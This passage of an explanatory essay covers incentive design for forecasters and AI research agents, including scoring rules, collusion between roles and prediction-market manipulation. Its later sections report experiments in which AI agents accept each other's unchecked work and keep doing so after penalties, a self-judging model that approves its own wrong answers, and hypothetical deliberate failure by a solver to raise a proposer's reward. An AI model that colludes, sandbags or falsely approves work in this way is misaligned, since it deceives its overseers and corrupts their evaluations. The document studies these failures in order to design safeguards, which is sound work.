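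The other drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take an option it thinks is worse. This does little harm to the energy company, because wind is only 6.7 percentage points more likely to make a profit than solar, so choosing solar 5% of the time lowers the company's chance of a profit by a third of a percentage point. It would be unacceptable if one of the options were a drug that everyone expected to kill patients. Forecasters wouldn't believe a promise to run that trial occasionally, so they would have no reason to be honest about the drug.

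### Paying for a good recommendation

If the chooser wants only a good decision, it can ask one expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts of every option. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company offer the expert a percentage of the profit. Her interests then match the company's, so it can always follow her advice without randomizing.

The expert can also reveal how good she thinks the recommended option is. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that every suitable payment rule amounts to giving or selling her shares in the project. Let $y$ be the project's eventual value and $m$ the expected value that the expert states. One of their simplest rules pays, apart from a constant,

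$$my-\tfrac{1}{2}m^2.$$

This works like buying $m$ shares at a price that starts at zero and rises with each purchase. The expert buys until the price reaches what she thinks a share is worth, which reveals her estimate. If the true expected value is $\mu$, an honest report earns $\mu^2/2$ on average. If a profit counts as 1 and a loss as 0, she earns 0.08 on average by recommending wind and 0.056 by recommending solar, so she recommends wind and reports a 40% chance of profit.

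Othman and Sandholm's result doesn't apply to this rule because the rule isn't symmetric, since it builds in a preference for profit. But the company learns only the expected value of the option the expert recommends, and nothing about the others. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment rule can also give her a strict incentive to reveal, say, the risk of a disaster without undermining her incentive to recommend the best option.

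If the company also rewards accuracy, the expert may earn more by recommending a bad option. Suppose the best option could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while another option is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under the Brier-type score from the energy example, the expert expects to be paid 0.1 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one. This is easy-experiment selection again, even though the expert only gives advice.

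Boeken and colleagues recover some of the lost detail by adding a small accuracy bonus to a payment based on the project's value. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two options, so it can never make a worse option more attractive. In the energy example, with profit counted as 1, the bonus must stay below 0.067. The company needs to know a safe limit before it hears the forecasts, and if two options are nearly equal in expected value, the bonus must be nearly zero.

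When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting anyone bet that the project will fail, since that person would profit from giving bad advice. Hudson makes the more basic objection that paying for results requires the decision maker to state how good each result is, which is often difficult. Hudson also points out that some actions could change the decision maker's own preferences or ability to report honestly. Judging how good a result is can be especially hard for a research funder, because the value of an experiment may not be clear for years.

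### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the full set of forecasts but asks at least two forecasters for it. Each forecaster's final score is her own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the final scores always add up to zero. The decision maker believes the most favorable forecast for each option, then takes the option that looks best.

Suppose two experts both know that solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit and wind has a 2/5 chance. If one of them claims that wind has no chance, the company believes the other and invests in wind anyway, and the liar loses 8/25 to her rival. If both tell this lie, the company invests in solar, but the experts tie and earn nothing. The lie isn't stable, because either expert could then tell the truth about wind, which would lead the company to invest in it, and win 8/25 from the other.

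Neither expert can get ahead of the other by steering toward an easier question, since an easier question helps both equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes the best option and receives honest forecasts for it, without randomizing. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring can achieve this. The experts have only a weak incentive to be honest about the other options, because those forecasts aren't scored. A decision maker who needs those forecasts too can randomize, but only among options it would be willing to take if it knew the truth, so it never has to include the lethal drug.

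Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Under standard training, a network could improve its score by influencing the choice of action. Its accuracy on the chosen actions rose while its accuracy across all actions fell, and the simulated user stopped getting better results. Networks trained against a copy of themselves became more accurate on both measures, and the user's results kept improving. Training against a copy could also remove steering that a network had already learned.

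The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. When their information differs, a forecaster can again gain by steering the choice. Suppose one expert thinks that solar has a 50% chance and wind 40%. Her rival agrees about wind but knows that solar's true chance is 20%. The company averages their forecasts, a method that Hudson shows also works for two fully informed experts. If both are honest, the averages are 35% for solar and 40% for wind, so the company chooses wind and the rival earns nothing for her better information. If the rival lowers her wind forecast to 25%, the average for wind falls to 32.5%, the company chooses solar, and she expects to win $2(0.5-0.2)^2 = 0.18$.

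Hudson calls this assumption the main theoretical gap. In one version of the experiment, the competing predictions came from the same network with different parts switched off at random, and steering did not return. But those predictions differed because of random noise, whereas two separately built research agents may each have information the other lacks.

### Removing luck and protecting the answer key

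Boeken and colleagues ask whether an ordinary scoring rule could still work if the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each option. In their traffic example, if congestion on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, send everyone to Route B, and be right about Route B. They prove that when forecasts can influence the choice in arbitrary ways, ordinary scoring rules fail in general, even when every option has some chance of being chosen.

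One of their solutions is to remove the part of the score that comes from luck. If the same option produces $n$ independent yes-or-no results, a share $\hat p$ of which are "yes", and the forecast was $f$, the corrected penalty is

$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

On average this equals $(q-f)^2$, where $q$ is the true probability, so the penalty no longer includes the question's own uncertainty, $q(1-q)$. An honest forecaster who knows $q$ expects a penalty of zero on every option and has no reason to prefer an easy one. The chooser doesn't need to know the selection probabilities, but it needs at least two results per option. As with Hudson's method, a lie about an option that nobody takes is still not penalized.

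If a coin is flipped twice and the agent says 50%, its penalty is 0.25 when the results match and −0.25 when they differ, which averages to zero. The correction removes the penalty due to randomness in the experiment, but not the penalty due to the agent's ignorance of a fixed answer. A contested experiment gives the same result both times, so the correction is zero and the agent still expects a penalty of 0.24. If the routine experiments also have fixed answers, the agent expects a penalty of 0.0475 on those and has as much reason to steer toward them as before.

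*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which an adviser's report influences not only the decision, as it should, but also the verdict on whether she was right. The paper therefore separates the record of the decision, which can draw on everyone's advice, from the evaluation of each adviser, which must rest on evidence that her own report didn't shape. That evidence can come from hidden tests, later audits or other advisers' reports. Labelling two runs of a language model "decision" and "evaluation" doesn't separate them in this way if the evaluation run reads the adviser's summary.

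The paper also bounds the loss from imperfect separation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the probability of any verdict and what it would be if the adviser had no influence on the evaluation, and let $L$ be the range of possible payments. The advantage of honesty then shrinks by at most $2L\varepsilon$. If payments vary by up to $100 and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, honesty must be worth over $4 more than dishonesty under perfect separation to be sure of keeping its advantage. Half of this maximum loss comes from the adviser changing the verdict and half from her pandering to an evaluator who is already biased. Raising all the payments doesn't help, because the loss rises in proportion.

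A research agent that writes its own measuring code or summarizes its own results for a judge can have a large $\varepsilon$. But independent evaluation doesn't stop the agent from using its forecasts to steer which experiment is run. Della Penna acknowledges that when only the chosen option produces a result, the designer still needs randomization, competing forecasters or one of the other remedies to get honest forecasts.

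### Forecasters with a stake in the choice

All of these methods become less reliable if the forecaster cares which option wins for reasons unrelated to her score. When two options are close, she can reverse their order with only a small loss in expected score. Suppose the energy expert would receive a commission on solar panels, and the company uses the 95% and 5% rule with reweighted scores. Lowering her wind forecast from 40% to just under 33.3% reduces her expected score by about 0.009 and raises the chance of a solar investment from 5% to 95%. Any commission worth more than about 0.01 on the same scale makes the lie worthwhile.

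*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) notes that existing decision scoring rules don't detect such private stakes. In the closest earlier work, Craig Boutilier compensates the expert for what she loses when the decision goes against her. This restores honesty if the decision maker knows how much she cares about the decision, but otherwise it only limits the harm from dishonest reports. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same compensation to language model agents whose reports about their own relevance determine which of them get a scarce resource, and adds audits to make lying less attractive.

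AI research agents can have stakes like these too. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly will favor short experiments, and one that has already drafted a paper may favor experiments that support it. Rewarding the agent only for its forecasts removes the most obvious conflicts.

### A rule for research agents

The simplest safeguard is to select the experiments before anyone reads the agent's predictions. The organizer can choose from descriptions of the experiments, from earlier results, or from the forecasts of another model that gains nothing from the choice. It then records the selection and asks the agent to predict only those experiments. An ordinary proper scoring rule then works, because the agent's predictions cannot change which experiments the organizer runs. In a project with several rounds, the organizer also has to keep the agent's earlier predictions out of later selections.

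This makes no use of the agent's own knowledge of which experiments are uncertain. An organizer who wants to use that knowledge should also run some of the other experiments at random and reweight the scores. For example, it could run the 16 experiments with forecasts closest to 50% and draw another four at random from the remaining 84. Each of those 84 has a 1 in 21 chance of being drawn, so the organizer multiplies the scores of the four by 21, leaves the other 16 scores unchanged, and divides the total by 100, the size of the pool. An honest agent then expects an average Brier score of 0.096, while the agent that claims 99% on every contested experiment and coin flip now expects 0.139.

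The table compares ways of running 20 experiments, assuming honest forecasts. The last column shows how much the average worsens when the agent gets a randomly drawn routine experiment wrong at 95% confidence.

| Selection | Useful information | Weight on random draws | Effect of one wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 closest to 50% | 14.6 bits (5.7 if the agent lies) | None | Not applicable |
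| 16 closest to 50%, 4 at random | 12.1 bits | 21 | 0.19 |
| 10 closest to 50%, 10 at random | 8.9 bits | 9 | 0.08 |
| All 20 at random | 8.2 bits | 5 | 0.05 |

With only four random draws, one surprise can triple the agent's score. Over thousands of training rounds these swings average out, so reweighting suits training. An evaluator ranking a few agents after a single round of 20 experiments would do better to fix the selection first.

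## Preventing and detecting collusion between the roles

Collusion is coordination between roles that raises their rewards without producing better questions or better answers. It can do more damage than a single forecaster who lies to steer the choice of experiment, because one party can choose or judge the questions to suit the other. Separating the roles makes collusion possible, since an agent that chooses, answers and resolves every question itself has no one to collude with.

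### Which roles can gain by cooperating

| Who cooperates | What they can do | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser and answerer | Leak questions in advance, or pick ones the answerer finds easy | Anyone who relies on the answerer's score |
| Chooser and reference forecaster | Pick questions that only the reference can answer | The answerer, who looks worse than it is |
| Answerer and resolver | Accept wrong or unchecked answers as correct | People who bet the other way or use the answer |
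| One party behind several accounts | Make rivals look worse, or secretly fill two roles | Honest entrants |

A reference forecaster normally discourages an adversary from choosing coin flips, because the adversary earns only the amount by which the answerer's Brier score exceeds the reference's. This safeguard fails if the adversary learns how a coin landed and tells the reference. In the invented pool of 100 experiments, an honest adversary earns 0.08 on average by choosing a contested experiment. With a leaked coin flip, the reference's Brier score is 0 and the answerer's is 0.25, so the adversary earns 0.25, about three times as much.

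PAIRED, the maze-building method that rewards a proposer when a second solver beats the first, works best if the proposer and the second solver coordinate. If they don't, the first solver only has to become as good as the second, according to *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021). Dennis and colleagues prove that the first solver will do at least as well as the second in every maze once no player can gain by changing its strategy. Their proof relies on the first solver being able to copy the second's strategy. The first solver can't copy a strategy that depends on a secret, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases where the proposer passes the second solver a password.

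One person with several accounts can exploit scores that compare forecasters with each other. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who creates puppet accounts that forecast badly on the questions she answers. Suppose ten other people average 0.20 on a question and she scores 0.15, so she beats them by 0.05. If she adds five puppets that each score 0.81, the others' average rises to 0.40 and she appears to beat it by 0.25. The puppets also improve her rivals' relative scores on that question, so she does best on questions that few serious forecasters answer. Comparing people with the median forecast partly defends against this, because a minority of puppets moves a median much less than an average.

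Puppet accounts can also be accurate. In the simplest lottery that Witkowski and colleagues designed to keep forecasters honest, an average forecaster who owns ten of 100 accounts wins about 10% of the time instead of 1%. Hudson's method, which scores forecasters against each other so that their scores add up to zero, fails completely if one party owns every account. That party can then steer the decision without lowering its total score, which is zero whatever it reports. An independent forecaster restores the penalty for lying, because the owner loses points to her when it lies about the option that the decision maker takes.

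### Joint payoffs of a proposer and a solver

In proposer-solver training, the reward formulas determine whether the two models can raise their combined reward by colluding. The following calculation, which is illustrative and not a published result, adds the solver's reward (its solve rate $s$) to the proposer's reward for the same question.

| Solve rate $s$ | Total if the proposer earns $1-s$ (0 when $s$ is 0 or 1) | Total if the proposer earns $1-2\lvert s-0.5\rvert$ |
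|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1 | 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 | 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Under the $1-s$ reward, the proposer and solver together get 1 from any question that the solver answers correctly at least once, and they can never get more. On those questions, one model gains only what the other loses. They can raise their total only by avoiding questions on which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a proposer that maximizes its expected reward writes questions that the solver has a 26% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, and all eight attempts fail 9% of the time. Avoiding those failures would raise the average total from 0.91 to 1, but this would not harm the organizer, because the solver learns nothing from questions on which every attempt fails.

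With the even-split reward, by contrast, the proposer and solver can raise their combined reward by colluding. Suppose the proposer writes questions so easy that the solver could always answer them. If the solver answers honestly, it earns 1 and the proposer earns 0. If the solver gets half of them wrong on purpose, it earns 0.5 and the proposer earns 1, so the total rises from 1 to 1.5. The proposer gains twice as much as the solver loses, so it could compensate the solver.

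The pair would also earn 1.5 from questions that the solver gets right half the time when it tries its best. Deliberate failure therefore earns no more than well-chosen questions do, but it works with easy questions, which take much less skill to write, and the solve rates look identical. R-Zero, which uses the even-split reward, makes this collusion even easier because it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. A solver could earn the pair 1.5 on a meaningless question by dividing its attempts between two answers.

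The constant total also depends on giving both roles the same weight. If a designer trains a pair on a combined reward and counts the solver's part twice, the total becomes $2s+(1-s)=1+s$, where $s$ is the solve rate (between 0 and 1), and the pair gets a higher reward for easier questions. If the proposer's part counts twice, the total is $2-s$, and the pair again gets a higher reward when the solver fails on purpose.

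### Whether training would produce deliberate failure

Training with separate rewards discourages the solver from failing deliberately. A deliberate mistake earns 0 and a correct answer earns 1, so the solver learns to give the correct answer. The proposer's gain has no effect on the solver's training, and the proposer has no direct way to reward the solver for failing.

A shared reward would remove this protection. If a designer trained both roles on the sum of their rewards, the even-split formula would reward deliberate mistakes on easy questions until the solver failed half of them. The $1-s$ formula would not, but its sum is the same for nearly every question, so the proposer would have almost no reason to prefer a useful question to a trivial one.

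Many systems also use one model for both roles. Pu and colleagues used a single model with two prompts, and the coding experiments in *CompassPlay* shared one set of weights. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one model play both a challenger and a solver with opposing goals. The designer can still train each role's output on that role's reward alone, but because the weights are shared, a change made for one role can affect the other.

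Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, saw this happen with agents that both did tasks and checked each other's work. Training only the checking made the agents worse at their own tasks until the researchers also rewarded the task work. A model whose proposer role benefits from the solver's mistakes might similarly come to make more of them.

Agents that remember earlier rounds and reason about each other could collude without any change in their weights. The solver could deliberately fail half of the easy questions now and expect more easy questions in return. Each agent would have to recognize what the other was doing and expect to keep working with it.

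There appears to be no published experiment that tests whether a proposer and a solver collude, or whether a solver fails on purpose to raise a proposer's reward. The closest training result is the collapse that Pu and colleagues observed when they removed the gate, after which the solver learned to give one uniform answer. However, the solver earned reward for agreeing with itself, so it did not need the proposer's cooperation.

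*DARC* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to argue that training a questioner toward a 50% success rate alongside its solver is unstable, and it trains the two separately. Although instability is a different problem from collusion, separate training would also make it harder for the two to collude.

### Agents that approve each other's work

The evidence about cooperation between answerers and resolvers is much better. Shi and colleagues (2026) built a game, also used in PROVE, in which two AI agents each complete a task and then check the other's work. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so neither can read a complete log and the rules always require them to reject.

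In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the rewards favored accepting a partner's work without checking it. An agent earned 10 points if its verdict matched whether the work was correct, and about 87% of the work was correct, so accepting without checking earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. Across ten models, pairs began accepting each other's unchecked work in 93.6% of runs. Each agent would gain by accepting even if its partner didn't, so two agents learning the same shortcut explains much of this behavior, although some pairs explicitly agreed to it.

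A penalty for accepting wrong work is an unreliable remedy. Suppose a verdict earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting bad work. If a share $p$ of the work is correct, accepting without checking is unprofitable only when

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

To keep the resolver checking, the penalty must exceed about 11 when 87% of the work is correct and 196 when 99% is, so checking gets harder to maintain as the answerer becomes more reliable. PROVE instead rewards verdicts by the evidence behind them. Without the log, accepting scores −1 and rejecting scores 0. With it, a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. Training a 27-billion-parameter model this way reduced mutual acceptance of unchecked work from 65% of episodes to 1%, with no detectable change in how well it did its own tasks.

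In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what an operator can do once the habit has formed. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents after each pair had accepted unchecked work twice, then continued every history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents still accepted unchecked work.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
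| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unchecked acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, plus a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Cahyono replaced one agent and stopped the reward, the new agent never accepted unchecked work, but its partner still accepted it in 56% to 99% of verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, even a new agent built on a different model often learned to accept unchecked work. In 69 of 90 such runs, the pair was colluding again within five episodes.

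Making honest checking possible was the most effective change. When the agents learned that they could send complete logs, they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. An organizer who finds resolvers approving everything should therefore first ask whether they have the time and access to check the work.

A model that judges its own answers fills both roles at once. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school math problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed around 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning first. When a model reasoned step by step and got about 84% of problems right, the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only about nine percentage points. Approval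 cannot exceed 100%, so this gap cannot be larger than the share of wrong answers.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, shows how a chooser can come to depend on an answerer. Epoch AI produced it with money from OpenAI, whose models were among those it would test. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because its contract required permission to disclose the partnership. It disclosed the partnership around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, but gave details of ownership and access only later.

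Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

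The access mattered because o3's score was unusually high. Fortune (2025) reported that it scored just over 25%, while Epoch AI said that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologized for the lack of openness. In a reply reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. He also pointed to the withheld set as an independent check, but that set wasn't finished, so it couldn't yet confirm the score.

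None of these accounts offers evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. It could try several versions of a model on the problems and announce the one that did best. That version's score would be higher than it would get on new problems. Rivals without the questions couldn't do this.

Epoch AI accepted the money because good problems are expensive. A benchmark developer that refuses money from the companies it tests has to find another funder or make do with fewer problems. Disclosing OpenAI's funding and access from the start would have cost much less than refusing the money, and it would have let readers judge the score for themselves. Our World in Data disclosed in a January 2026 dataset note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

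### Traders who know or influence the outcome

In prediction markets, a trader can often collude with someone outside the market who knows or decides the answer. In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors indicted a military reservist and a civilian for allegedly using classified information to bet ahead of the June 2025 war with Iran. Trades like these can make a price more accurate, but the profits reflect access to secrets rather than forecasting skill, and they give people with secrets a reason to leak them.

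Traders may also put pressure on the resolver's sources. Emanuel Fabian (2026), military correspondent of The Times of Israel, describes this first-hand in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*. He had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near Jerusalem on March 10, 2026. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles didn't count, so those who had bet "no" wanted him to write that only debris from an interception had fallen.

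One bettor offered another journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Other people sent threats, including one that said Fabian was about to cost them $900,000. Washington Post journalists reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to a Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian refused to change the story and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

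Fabian had no official role in the market and no stake in it. A rule limiting what resolvers can bet wouldn't have protected him, because the bettors targeted the evidence a resolver would read. Bettors have more people to persuade when a contract relies on several independent sources.

Inventing evidence may be cheaper. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 survey by a little-known pollster that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. Shares in her re-election on PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. A political scientist suspected that the people behind the poll wanted attention and a chance to profit, but the pollster denied trying to move the market.

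A trader who holds a contract on a financial price can change the result by trading the asset itself. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After the contract launched in February 2026, net buying or selling of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was nearly four times as large when the contract's odds were close to even, which is when a small price change is most likely to change the result.

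About a quarter of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds in the close contests, and about a tenth in the others. News would have moved the price permanently, so the partial reversal is what one would expect if manipulators were trading. Some of the closing trades may also have reflected real news, since most of the movement didn't reverse in that time.

Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual closing trades, about 1,600, as manipulated. In these windows, a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the end lost 34% of the time when the closing trades went against it. In normal windows, such favorites lost 1% of the time. They identified 821 likely manipulators among about 243,000 accounts. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, where ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and broke even in the others.

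The researchers identified the manipulators by their profits, so some may have just been lucky. A later rule change provides stronger evidence. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price during the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect, and the unusual trading largely disappeared.

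In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the same definition made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the next 79 days, they made $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected accounts with high earlier profits, but this doesn't explain why the closing trades also returned to normal. A longer contract seems to help too. In Polymarket's 15-minute version, closing trades rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. These results suggest that an exchange certifying a contract should consider its length and settlement formula as carefully as its data source.

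### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard to add to proposer-solver training is a reward that sums to a constant. Lu and colleagues give the proposer $1-s$ even when every attempt fails, so the total is always 1. The proposer then gains from asking impossible questions, so the designer needs a good gate to keep them out. The total is also constant only for each question, so if the pair can choose how many questions to do, it can collect more reward by rushing through trivial ones.

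#### Different owners and models

Giving the roles to different owners removes the most direct reason to collude, as long as neither owner pays the other. Using different models is less reliable. When Zhou had judges from three model families vote on the self-trained model's wrong answers, they unanimously accepted 55% of them, up from 44% before the training. One was the model's own judge, but the two that had played no part in its training also accepted more wrong answers afterward, rising from 48% to 57% and from 76% to 92%. Cahyono's newcomers also picked up their partners' habit when the partners came from a different model family.

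Separate owners are also harder to coordinate. Companies may not want to show a rival their unreleased models or research plans, and a small field may have few qualified people without ties to each other.

#### Sealed and late-drawn questions

An organizer can limit leaks by sealing the question pool and drawing from it at the last moment. Suppose someone tells the invented research agent the results of ten of the 20 contested experiments. If a friendly chooser then picks those ten and ten routine ones, the agent's expected Brier score is 0.024. A uniform draw of 20 from the whole pool gives an expected score of 0.072 with the leak and 0.096 without it. The late draw therefore removes two-thirds of the agent's advantage, even if nobody discovers the leak.

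Drawing questions late from a pool requires the organizer to prepare many that nobody will use and to keep equipment ready for any of the experiments. It also gives forecasters less time for research. A late draw doesn't protect against a leak of the entire pool, so whoever stores the questions should have no stake in the scores.

#### Audits with a third answerer

A third answerer can expose deliberate failure by attempting a random sample of the questions. If the solver gets half of them wrong and a third answerer of similar ability gets five out of five right, the organizer has reason to be suspicious, because an answerer with a 50% chance on each question would do this only 3% of the time. A more capable answerer would find honest questions easy too. A good choice is therefore a copy of the solver saved before it began working with the proposer, since training should not have made the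 solver worse at easy questions.

The auditor should also answer before it sees anyone else's answer. Zhou found that a model asked to work out the problem again while judging still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. This works only if the auditor can solve the problem, so it helps little with open research questions.

In the joint-payoff example, deliberate failure earns the pair 0.5 per question. If the organizer audits one question in 20 and always recognizes deliberate failure, the fine has to exceed 10, which is ten times the most a solver can earn on one question. Real audits produce false alarms, and a fine that large would be unfair to a solver that made one honest mistake. An organizer would do better to look for a pattern over many questions before imposing a penalty. Cahyono's results suggest that some AI agents will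 barely respond to fines, even when told what they did wrong.

#### Restricted trading

An exchange can bar people who know or control an outcome from trading on it, as Kalshi does for its contracts on drug approvals. This makes profits a fairer measure of skill and reduces the reward for leaking secrets. But the price then leaves out what insiders know, and insiders can evade the ban by trading through a friend's account. An exchange can also cap the size of bets, which reduces the incentive to bribe or threaten anyone. However, a person with many accounts can get around a per-account cap, and the cap also limits honest traders who have found a large error in the price.

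#### Resolvers with limited stakes

When nobody can keep resolvers from betting, an organizer can try to make honest resolution pay more than cheating. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, propose that a group of arbiters vote on the answer. Each share pays the fraction of arbiters who vote "yes", so if seven out of ten do, it pays 70 cents. One of ten arbiters can change the value of a share by only 10 cents. The organizer assigns arbiters after trading closes, so nobody can buy shares in a market knowing she will judge it.

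The organizer also pairs each arbiter with a random colleague and pays both if their votes agree, with a higher payment for agreeing on the less expected answer. If an arbiter holds $n$ shares and there are $m$ arbiters, honesty is her best choice when

$$k \ge \frac{2n}{m\delta}.$$

Here $k$ sets the size of the payments, and $\delta$ measures how clear the question is. To get $\delta$, take the chance an arbiter who saw "yes" would give that a colleague also saw "yes", and subtract the chance the arbiter would give after seeing "no". It is near 1 for a question like who won a basketball final, and lower for one like whether a candidate lied in a debate.

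Suppose one of ten arbiters holds 100 shares. She could gain $10 by lying, so $k$ has to be at least $20 if the question is perfectly clear, and about $67 if $\delta$ is 0.3. Total payments to the ten arbiters could then reach $200 or $667. Adding arbiters doesn't lower this maximum. Each one has less influence and so needs a smaller payment, but there are more of them to pay.

Trading fees would fund the payments. Freeman and colleagues calculate that a fee of roughly 4% to 5% is enough for a clear question if no arbiter accounts for more than 0.1% of the money at risk, even if she could buy all her shares at the lowest possible price. On a 50-cent share, that is more than two cents, about twice what Gu and colleagues' agent paid per share on Kalshi. A small market in which one arbiter has a large stake would need a higher fee or an outside subsidy.

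This arrangement protects against one arbiter with a conflict of interest, but not against a group of them. Honesty is each arbiter's best choice only if the others are honest. If all ten agree to vote "yes" regardless of the facts, their votes always match and they all get paid. The organizer also can't tell which trades belong to arbiters, or whether one person owns several accounts, so it can't enforce a limit on anyone's stake.

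In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantees behind payments for agreement don't carry over directly when the same people trade and verify evidence. In their design, traders submit evidence, such as test questions that compare two AI models, and the market can resolve based on that evidence. A language model checks each item, and anyone who disagrees with its verdict can stake money to dispute it. The stake discourages frivolous disputes, but a mistake is corrected only if someone notices it and risks money to dispute it.
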